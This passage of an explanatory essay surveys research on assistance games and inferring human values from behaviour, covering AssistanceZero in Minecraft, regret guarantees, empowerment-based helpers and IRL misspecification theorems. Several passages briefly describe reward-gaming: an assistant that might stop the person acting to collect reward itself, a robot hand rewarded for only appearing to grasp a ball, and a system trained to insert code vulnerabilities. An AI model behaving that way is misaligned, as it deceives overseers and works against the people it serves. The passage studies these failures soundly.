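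For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the building game Minecraft, where an assistant must help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. Some tasks, such as digging a foundation the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

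Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when good results follow it. It failed because the rewards were a noisy measure of whether the assistant's actions were good. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, and even a sensible guess about the house was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

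The best version of PPO received reward only for the assistant's own actions, plus an extra training signal for placing the right blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. An assistant that scored a point for every bill it paid would have a reason to keep Ana from paying any.

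AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant doesn't know the reward or what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero has to predict both:

1. From everything that has happened so far, the network predicts which block belongs in each cell of the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action.
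2. The search simulates possible actions by the assistant. For each one, it draws an action for the person from the network's predictions and works out the resulting state.
3. It scores the result by averaging the reward over the predicted goals, and uses the network's estimate of the value of anything that happens later.
4. After many simulations, the assistant chooses among its actions, favouring the ones that the search explored most.
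5. Training adjusts the network towards the search's choices, the actual goals, the person's actual actions and the rewards that followed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 building tasks, using houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
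| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off its search during the test, so its advantage did not come from extra computation at that stage. Without memory, however, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, as one would expect when the evidence about a goal is spread over many actions.

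How well an assistant helped also depended on the model of a person used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. Two chose actions mainly to maximise reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality, the standard behavioural model. Both predicted people's moves badly and finished about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. The standard model may therefore be a poor choice for training assistants, even ones that plan well.

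Sixteen study participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

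The study is good evidence that an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals can produce an assistant that real people find useful, but weaker evidence that this approach beats the usual way of training assistants. The imitation-trained assistant learned from simulated play and only nine sessions with a human helper, and the study did not include a comparison with full RLHF. The task also suited the theory because participants could display the plan on the screen, so they knew the goal exactly, and the goal never changed while they were building.

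### What theory can guarantee

Experiments cannot show how well an assistant could do in untested games. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for a repeated game with T rounds. The person has a preference that may change from round to round. In each round, the person takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing the action but not the preference. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

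They measure success with a version of regret:

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward achieved)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most if both players had known all the preferences from the start. With α = 1, the players have to match it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They give the person and the assistant efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least about 63 per cent of the best possible reward.

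Progress towards that level may be slow, because at this rate it takes sixteen times as many rounds to halve the bound on regret per round. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds. In the proof, the person changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the assistant can keep up.

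The 63 per cent guarantee cannot be improved in general. Suppose Ana has a hundred possible wishes but only five signals she can send. The assistant gives one response to each signal, so the best it can do is pick five responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists already knew that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee a better factor in every assistance game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant could still do much better in a particular game.

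The guarantee would be hard to apply to Ana. It requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, as if she scored each response, and it requires her to follow her half of the algorithm. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing how the two had played so far, regret could grow in proportion to T. With three signals and at least four possible preferences, the pair could lose at least a quarter of a point per round, however long they played. No adversary chooses Ana's preferences, but they may well depend on what the assistant has done.

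### Helping without inferring a reward

When a reward function is hard to infer, an assistant might try to help without one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed increasing the person's control over the environment instead, so that she can reach her goal whatever it is. This control is called *empowerment*, and researchers measure it by how much information a person's action carries about the states that follow. If Ana can go through either of two doors and both lead to the same room, her choice carries no information. If they lead to different rooms and she is equally likely to choose either, it carries one bit, and with four equally likely doors to four different rooms it carries two. An assistant that unlocks doors therefore helps her even if it doesn't know where she is going.

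*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) shows that greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of a Boltzmann-rational person's average reward, if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state and that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Because the guarantee applies to the average over those goals, it doesn't protect someone whose goal requires fewer options.

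Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated person trained to imitate human players. In all three kitchens, their assistant scored higher than one that inferred a reward. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91 against 39. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69 there, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline. They did not test the method with real people.

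They also point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Similarly, money in Ana's pension gives her less control now because she cannot touch it until she is old, so an assistant that gave most weight to her empowerment over the next few years would keep the money in her current account.

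*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often start well but keep writing past the point where they can infer what the programmer wants. To prevent this, Ellis and colleagues take human-written programs, cut each one at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. They keep the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that stretch and stop. It learns to complete the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

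In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but people accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. A similar assistant could write the opening of Ana's letter and stop before accepting or refusing the invitation. This help is useful but modest, and it leaves every real decision to her. The assistant also relies on what is predictable for people in general, so it may fail to stop at a choice that only Ana would regard as a decision.

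*Adaptive play* is another way to avoid inferring a reward. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) describes an algorithm that adjusts a helper's policy through repeated interaction with someone who is trying to minimise a cost. The helper observes only that person's actions, and it does not try to reconstruct the cost or how the cost would change if the helper acted differently. Isa and colleagues prove that the pair reaches the best policies if the cost's slope does not change too abruptly and there are no points where small changes stop helping although a better solution exists elsewhere. The algorithm also converged in their experiments, one with people and machines and one in which a learning program balanced a pole on a moving cart.

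Such a helper lacks an estimate of the goal that people could inspect or that could be used in a later model. It also needs to repeat the task, which is possible when balancing a pole or sorting mail, but Ana may sell her flat only once.

### The challenge from language models

Critics argue that assistance games stayed in toy settings while the field moved to language models. By 2022, RLHF was the usual way to train an AI assistant. It included neither a person acting alongside the assistant nor an explicit belief about that person's goals, yet it produced assistants that millions of people used. On this view, assistance games are too hard to solve at a useful scale and have given language model developers few ideas they need.

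There is much truth in this, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe the earlier successes as "very toy problems". The field is also small. An online overview, *Assistance games, assistive agents*, lists only five outputs, including AssistanceZero and two papers on helping without inferring a reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues reply that the difficulties are technical and that their results show how to overcome them. They also outline how an assistance game could replace RLHF. The actions would be messages in a conversation, and θ would be a written task description that the assistant could not see. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would gain by asking about anything unclear. It would also gain less from misleading the person, because the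 judge would have the task description. In a programming version, hidden tests could reward the assistant for fixing bugs that the person had not noticed.

This is a plausible answer to the complaint about scale, but Laidlaw and colleagues suggest it as future work and have not tested it. The assistant would also depend on how well one language model imitates people and how well another judges the results. And the method would work only for goals that somebody could write down. Ana wanted an assistant that learns from her behaviour partly because she could not say what she meant by "important".

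## Can behaviour show what a person values?

Ana's assistant could not work out her values from her behaviour alone, even if it had unlimited computing power and could predict exactly what she would do in any situation. Very different values can lead to the same behaviour, so the assistant also has to assume something about how she chooses.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Some ambiguity is harmless. If Ana values a quiet hotel at 2 and a noisy one at 1, her best choice is the same as if she valued them at 20 and 10, or 102 and 101. The assistant does not need to know which scale is right unless it has to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

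Other ambiguity disappears when the evidence is more varied. If Ana always takes the direct train, and the direct train is always the cheapest, the assistant can't tell whether she cares about changes or about price. It will find out when the direct train costs more. If a person always chose optimally, the assistant could answer every question like this by observing her in enough environments to cover every way actions might lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a related result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that combining evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity for people whose choices are partly random.

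Ana's life offers much less variety than that, and what the assistant learns in one setting may mislead it in another. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard behavioural models, a reward function learned in one environment can pick the wrong policies in another where actions have different effects, even if the model of the person is correct. A learned reward function may still transfer better than a copy of her habits, as Ng and Russell argued.

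*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a more serious ambiguity, which arises because people make systematic mistakes. If the assistant doesn't know how Ana departs from rationality, it can explain any choice either as something she wanted or as an error. Watching her in more situations may not help, because the assistant can explain her new choices in the same two ways. Her reward function is then *unidentifiable*, meaning that no amount of data would determine it.

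### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how she chooses, including her skill, habits and biases. They assume the assistant already knows her environment and her complete policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

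"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. A person's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

This planner is an extreme case, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe two others that do use the reward function and fit the behaviour just as well. Suppose Ana smokes. The three explanations are as follows.

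| Explanation | What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| She likes smoking and plans well | Whatever she does scores 1 and any alternative scores 0 | She picks the highest score |
| She wants nothing and acts by rote | Everything scores 0 | She follows a fixed rule, whatever the scores |
| She hates smoking and always picks the worst option | Whatever she does scores −1 and any alternative scores 0 | She picks the lowest score |

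All three explanations make the same predictions about everything Ana does, including when she smokes, whether she buys nicotine patches, and what she says when her doctor asks about her smoking. But an assistant that accepted the first would keep her supplied with cigarettes, one that accepted the second would have no reason to do anything, and one that accepted the third would try to stop her from smoking. Most people would say that she is addicted and would rather stop. That explanation also fits her behaviour, but no better than the others.

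It is tempting to reply that nobody chooses the worst option every time. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but their point is that we don't learn this from behaviour. In the Bayesian method, the assistant needs the probability of Ana's policy under each reward function:

P(policy given reward) = sum over planners of P(policy given reward and planner) × P(planner)

The last term is the probability of each way of choosing before the assistant has seen anything. The calculation cannot start without it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* cannot establish what *ought* to be without a further assumption.

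They also consider how much harm the assistant might do, using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The theorem concerns regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Suppose the assistant can buy Ana cigarettes, throw her cigarettes away or do nothing. Buying them is worth 10 if she likes smoking and −10 if she hates it, throwing them away is worth the reverse, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant buys cigarettes and she hates smoking, its regret is 20, the largest possible. Doing nothing gives a regret of 10 in either case, and no option can guarantee less.

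The general reason is that every reward function has an opposite. A policy's regret under a reward function and its regret under the opposite one add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two regrets must be half that gap or more. An assistant that thought it unlikely that Ana hates everything she does would expect to do much better than this worst case, but only because of what it assumed beforehand.

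### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Such results are common in machine learning, where researchers call them "no free lunch" theorems. They usually stop mattering once a learner prefers simple explanations. For instance, a scientist can fit infinitely many curves to a set of points, but will choose a straight line if one fits. Armstrong and Mindermann devote most of their paper to arguing that this remedy fails here.

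They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three extreme explanations of Ana's smoking are hardly any longer than that minimum, so they are among the simplest available. The first, for example, needs only the program for her policy, a line that gives 1 to whatever the policy would do and 0 to everything else, and a line that picks the highest score.

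The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that took one character to express the true explanation of Ana and millions of characters to express any other. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which a short program can do operations such as finding the highest score or changing a sign.

They also show that simplicity can't separate what a person wants from the exact opposite. Whatever the true explanation of Ana's behaviour is, we can build another by reversing the sign of her reward function and having the planner reverse it again before choosing. The new explanation is only slightly longer and predicts exactly the same behaviour.

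Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the extreme ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They cannot prove this and call it a conjecture. One of their reasons is that a full account of a person's biases needs an enormous amount of detail. In experiments by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what counts as irrational, so any explanation includes choices that do not come from the behaviour. They also note that people have searched for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one,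 though they accept that this is not proof.

These reasons are plausible, but the main argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If preferring simpler explanations can't distinguish Ana's values from their opposite, it isn't enough to make an assistant safe, even if the three extreme explanations are no simpler than the true one.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem either. If the measure also counts how long a program takes to run, the explanation that Ana acts by rote still does well, because it runs about as fast as her policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three extreme explanations. But a mixture that uses one of them for half of Ana's life and another for the rest could still meet that requirement.

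### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano reached much the same difficulty from the practical side. He imagines an assistant with unlimited computation and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the *easy goal inference problem*, because a real assistant would have far less information. He still thinks it is wide open, and very hard even when the person is making relatively simple decisions in a toy world.

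The table is not enough. Suppose Ana's assistant uses it to decide what to do with a letter from her pension fund. The table correctly predicts that she would leave the letter unopened for weeks, so the assistant does the same. Even if the table predicted everything Ana does, using it this way would only make the assistant imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than Ana, the assistant has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. Leaving the letter is sensible if she doesn't care about the pension, but if she is afraid of what the letter says, the assistant should open it and tell her gently.

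Ordinary machine learning does not help with this choice, because it improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, and these predictions are already perfect. An assistant can do better than the person only if it has a model of her mistakes, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". He doubts that it would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect much from asking what the human brain is really optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants from an assistant.

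This matters more as prediction improves. LongNAP, which predicts what people will do next on their phones, is still wrong most of the time. A far better version could do Ana's routine work as she would, saving her hours every week. But better prediction would bring the assistant no closer to knowing when she is making a mistake. Christiano is more optimistic about narrow tasks, where a simple model of people's errors is roughly right.

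### What if the behavioural model is slightly wrong?

Researchers don't know a person's planner, so they assume one, usually some version of the Boltzmann formula. The assumed model is always *misspecified* to some degree: its assumptions do not fully hold for the person it describes. This would be tolerable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward function.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate imagine an assistant with unlimited data and ask which errors in its behavioural model would still let it infer a good enough reward function. They use two standards for "good enough". The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank every policy in the same order.

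| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (a form of the maximum-entropy method) | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

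In the middle row, the assistant can learn which policies are best for Ana as long as the best action in each situation is the one she takes most often. This is true even if she is careful with money, careless with her calendar and worse at everything when she is tired. The condition fails when she usually does the wrong thing, for example if she smokes on most evenings and would rather not.

A wrong β does no harm here because, with unlimited data, the assistant knows exactly how often Ana makes each choice, and a wrong β only changes the scale of the rewards. In the example of the Friday meetings, a wrong β made the assistant badly overconfident because it had seen only one to three choices.

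None of these models is robust to an error about how heavily a person discounts later rewards (the discount factor) or about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would.

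One measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. At about 0.5, the two are nearly unrelated. If an assistant optimises one reward function in place of the other, a small distance also limits how much a person can lose, relative to the gap between her best and worst policies.

They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the assistant's method cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5. The theorem assumes that actions make some difference to what happens next and that any reward function is possible. It applies to any behavioural model that predicts the same behaviour after rewards are moved between earlier and later steps without changing the ranking of policies. All three standard models meet this condition.

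Suppose Ana can fly home directly or through Paris, and the assistant assumes her discount factor is 0.95, meaning that a reward one step later is worth 0.95 as much to her as the same reward now. Adding 950 to any reward function for arriving in Paris and subtracting 1,000 for leaving changes the value of going through Paris by 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0. The assistant predicts the same behaviour with or without this change, so it can't tell the two reward functions apart. But if Ana's real discount factor is 0.94, the change makes Paris more attractive by 950 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 10. With 95,000 and 100,000 instead, the difference is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the numbers increase, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can leave an error of any size in the reward function undetected.

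A similar theorem covers mistakes about what actions lead to. Suppose the assistant thinks that a posted letter has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, when the real chance is 80 per cent. It is considering two reward functions:

| Value to Ana | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on time | 10 | 20 |
| Letter late | 0 | −90 |
| Posting it, if 90% arrive on time | 9 | 9 |
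| Posting it, if 80% arrive on time | 8 | −2 |

At the rate the assistant assumes, both reward functions make posting worth 9, so it can't distinguish them by watching her post letters. But at the real rate, the value of posting differs a lot between them. If sending a courier is worth 5 under both, she should post the letter under A and send a courier under B.

Their other main result concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are inevitable when the assistant sees only a sample of Ana's choices. They prove that no continuous behavioural model (one in which slightly different rewards lead to slightly different behaviour) can guarantee a distance below 1, because nearly indifferent people behave almost identically. If β is 1 and a Monday meeting is worth 0.01 more to Ana than a Friday one, she will choose Monday 50.25 per cent of the time; if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75 per cent.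 A tiny error in the observed frequencies is therefore enough to confuse opposite preferences. Ruling out reward functions that are close to zero does not help, because adding 5 points to every action would move the rewards away from zero without affecting her choices.

Skalse and Abate call their results "a serious challenge" to using IRL to learn what people want. They are right that the guarantees fail, but the results are weaker evidence about how often an assistant would go wrong in practice. Each theorem describes the worst case, so a single bad example can prove it. The bad examples are also strange. For the discount factor to matter so much, Ana must be delighted to arrive in Paris and almost exactly as miserable to leave. In the last result, she hardly cares which meeting she gets, so she loses very little when the assistant is wrong.

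An assistant could exclude strange reward functions from the start, and Skalse and Abate agree that this may remove some of the problems. For example, if Ana cared about only one step in a sequence, an error in the discount factor would no longer affect which policy was best for her. But this is safe only if Ana's real reward function is not one of those excluded. Experiments are needed to determine how large the errors are for realistic people.

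### Known biases, missing options and mistaken feedback

One way to reduce misspecification is to build known biases into the behavioural model. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people discount exponentially, so each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. A common formula for the present value of a delayed reward under hyperbolic discounting is reward / (1 + k × delay), where k measures impatience.

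Suppose k is 1 per day, smoking a cigarette is worth 6 to Ana at once, and not smoking is worth 10 a day later. A week beforehand, smoking is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and not smoking is worth 10/9 = 1.11, so she plans not to smoke. When the time comes, smoking is worth 6 and not smoking is worth 10/2 = 5, so she smokes. Someone who discounted exponentially would never change her mind just because the cigarette had come closer. An assistant that assumed exponential discounting would therefore have to treat either her plan or her smoking as a random mistake. If she smoked most evenings, it would probably conclude that she liked smoking and that her plans were the mistakes.

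Owain Evans and colleagues developed a Bayesian method that infers biases such as hyperbolic discounting together with the person's preferences. This is an improvement for Ana because the method can explain both the plan and the cigarette without treating either as random. But it works because its designers chose in advance which biases to consider, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to anyone who leaves that choice open. The assistant must also decide whether to serve the Ana who plans or the Ana who smokes, and the method does not determine which of them is right.

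Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many behavioural models from psychology. They found that the wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward function and that a more accurate model reduced those errors, according to Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 article. The first finding supports the worry behind the theorems. The second is encouraging because it suggests that a better model usually gives a better answer, though this is not guaranteed.

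In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of writing them down. They estimated the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps, and found significant practical difficulties. This kind of method also needs a starting point, such as tasks where researchers already know what the person wants, or the assumption that people are close to rational.

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose Ana's booking site offers her a quiet hotel for £200 and a noisy one for £80, and she takes the quiet one. If the assistant wrongly believes that she also saw a quiet hotel for £120, it may conclude from her turning it down that she likes expensive hotels. Accounting for irrationality would not correct this mistake, because Ana chose sensibly from the hotels she saw. Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes of this kind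 and showed that they can be catastrophic.

Similar problems arise when people rate what an AI system has done. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle the hand seemed to be holding it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a rating of what the person *believed* had happened. If the system accounts for the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it can correctly infer that they want it to grasp the ball.

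In one example, someone reviews code. She cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. She rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she thinks none of the four has a vulnerability, her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them. A reward function that gives an extra point for each vulnerability fits her feedback perfectly, and a system trained on it would deliberately add vulnerabilities.

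Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she does notice. Her rating of it shows how she feels about vulnerabilities, so the system can infer her reward function correctly even though she still misses the other one. Similarly, if Ana gives a high rating to a letter without noticing that it concedes a point, the assistant could still learn that she doesn't want to concede from her rating of another letter where she did notice a concession.

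The solution works only if the system knows what the reviewer believed about each piece of code. Lang and Forré accept that exact knowledge of her beliefs is unrealistic. They prove that a less exact model would be enough, provided it could represent everything the true model can and her feedback left no ambiguity within it. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

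### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely infer one another's wishes and often agree about them, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which wishes are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One example might be that a person who keeps trying to give up a habit probably doesn't want the habit.

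How a person reaches a decision may provide further evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet by her opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls in either case, but a program that made the decision in the first way would look different from one that made it in the second. This difference would help only if someone could tell which parts of the program represented the cards and which represented Bob's behaviour. Ana's assistant could not come close to doing the same for her brain by watching her screen.

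Stuart Armstrong has since suggested that large language models could supply the normative assumptions. These models are trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise what others do. If a language model is given an account of Ana's failed attempts to stop smoking, its explanation will probably be addiction, and is unlikely to be that she always chooses what she hates most. An assistant could use judgements like these to give each combination of planner and reward function a starting probability.

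This reply accepts the theorem and offers a way to supply the further assumptions that the theorem shows are necessary. It may work well for a case like smoking, where most people would agree, but it is less reliable where people disagree. In a study by Joan Miller that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If Ana leaves a secure job to look after her neighbour, some people will think she made a mistake and others will think she acted on what she values most. The language model's answer will depend on whose writing it learned from, and observing Ana's behaviour can't show that the answer is wrong, because both explanations fit what she does.

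A different reply appeals to how values depend on one another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the fact that people care about many things without ever getting a chance to show it. He is sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he knows nothing about the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions. He infers this from more basic values that almost everyone has, such as staying healthy. The same reasoning applies to disasters that have never happened, which matters for an assistant that could cause one.

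He proposes that an assistant should represent why a person values something as well as how much. An outcome's value to a person is what it is worth in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other outcomes. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, not catching it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is worth 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6 to her. An ordinary IRL system that observed her getting the injection might infer that she enjoys being vaccinated. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would avoid flu in other ways, or that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she became immune.

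This could help with Ana's pension letters. If the assistant knows that she hopes to travel when she is old and is counting on the pension to pay for it, the assistant can infer that she cares about the pension. Fear then becomes a likelier explanation for the unopened letters than indifference. De Font-Reaulx therefore has a good answer to the objection that an assistant would need to see Ana's reaction to everything she might care about.

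But de Font-Reaulx's method does not remove the deeper ambiguity. It assumes that Ana values the means to her ends, which is an assumption about her planner. It also needs some basic values to start from, and if one of those is wrong, the error will spread to everything inferred from it. De Font-Reaulx also raises the problem of values that rest on false beliefs. If Ana smoked only because she wrongly thought it had almost no effect on her health, the assistant could reconstruct her reasoning perfectly and still not know whether to buy the cigarettes.

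Perhaps the most natural reply is that Ana can say what she values. The philosopher Travis LaCroix treats language as central to aligning AI with human values, and words do provide evidence that other acts don't. Ana can say that she wishes she could stop smoking, that she is avoiding the pension letters because they frighten her, or that she would have taken a cheaper hotel if she had seen one. The assistant might never learn these things just by watching her.

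In the formal argument, however, talking is another kind of behaviour. Ana's policy and Christiano's table already include everything she would say in reply to any question. If she always chose the worst option, she might also say the opposite of what she wanted. To learn from her words, the assistant must assume that she usually means what she says and has some idea of what she wants. This is still a normative assumption, but it is much weaker than a complete theory of how she makes decisions, and people rely on it every day.

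What a person says about her values is least reliable when she is unsure of them herself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. If Ana says on Sunday that she wants to give up smoking and on Friday asks the assistant to order a packet of cigarettes, she may be sincere both times. The assistant will understand both sentences but still have to decide which one to act on.

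## Do the assistant's concepts match the person's?

Even if the assistant has Ana's values exactly right, it has to match her words, such as "family" and "safe", to concepts in its own model of the world. The concept it picks for a word can agree with hers in every past case but differ in a new one.

In an invented example, Ana asks the assistant to keep family letters and throw the rest away after a month. To learn what she means, it studies 500 messages she has already sorted. Every relative who has written to her has her surname, and no other sender does. The neighbour she counts as family has never written. The rule "same surname" therefore sorts all 500 correctly. Years later, Ana's daughter marries and changes her name, and the assistant starts throwing the daughter's letters away after a month.

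Testing the rule more carefully on old messages would not have helped. If a rule is right 500 times out of 500, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.6 per cent of similar messages. The failure rate may stay below that limit even after the wedding. If 12 of the next 3,000 messages come from the daughter, the assistant is wrong about only 0.4 per cent of the messages, but those 12 are the ones Ana would most want to keep.

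This mistake, unlike an unidentifiable reward function, is easy to correct with the right evidence. One letter from a married aunt among the 500 would have ruled out the surname rule. An assistant that also considered "close relative" as a possible meaning could have noticed that the two rules gave different results for the daughter, and asked.

A current language model would probably avoid this mistake, because its training data includes many descriptions of weddings. The essay *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* argues that such errors arise when a system's concepts are cruder than a person's, and that ordinary progress in AI will mostly remove them. On this view, the harder problem is translating a person's goals into concepts richer than her own. The essay compares the gap between her concepts and those richer ones to the gap between a rat's model of the world and ours.

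### When the person has the simpler picture

People often act on a simplified picture of their situation because it makes planning easier, and an assistant that doesn't realise this will misread them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call this picture a *construal* in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They give the example of someone standing in a bike lane while she waits to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes she knows about the bike lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her, when more likely she hasn't noticed the lane.

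Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function and the construal together:

P(reward and construal given behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour given reward and construal) × P(reward and construal)

If Ana never claims a tax allowance, an assistant using this formula can consider that she may not know it exists.

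Rane and colleagues use an earlier theorem to limit how much this difference can matter. They compare the policies that the two methods learn, and show that the gap in value between them is at most

γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

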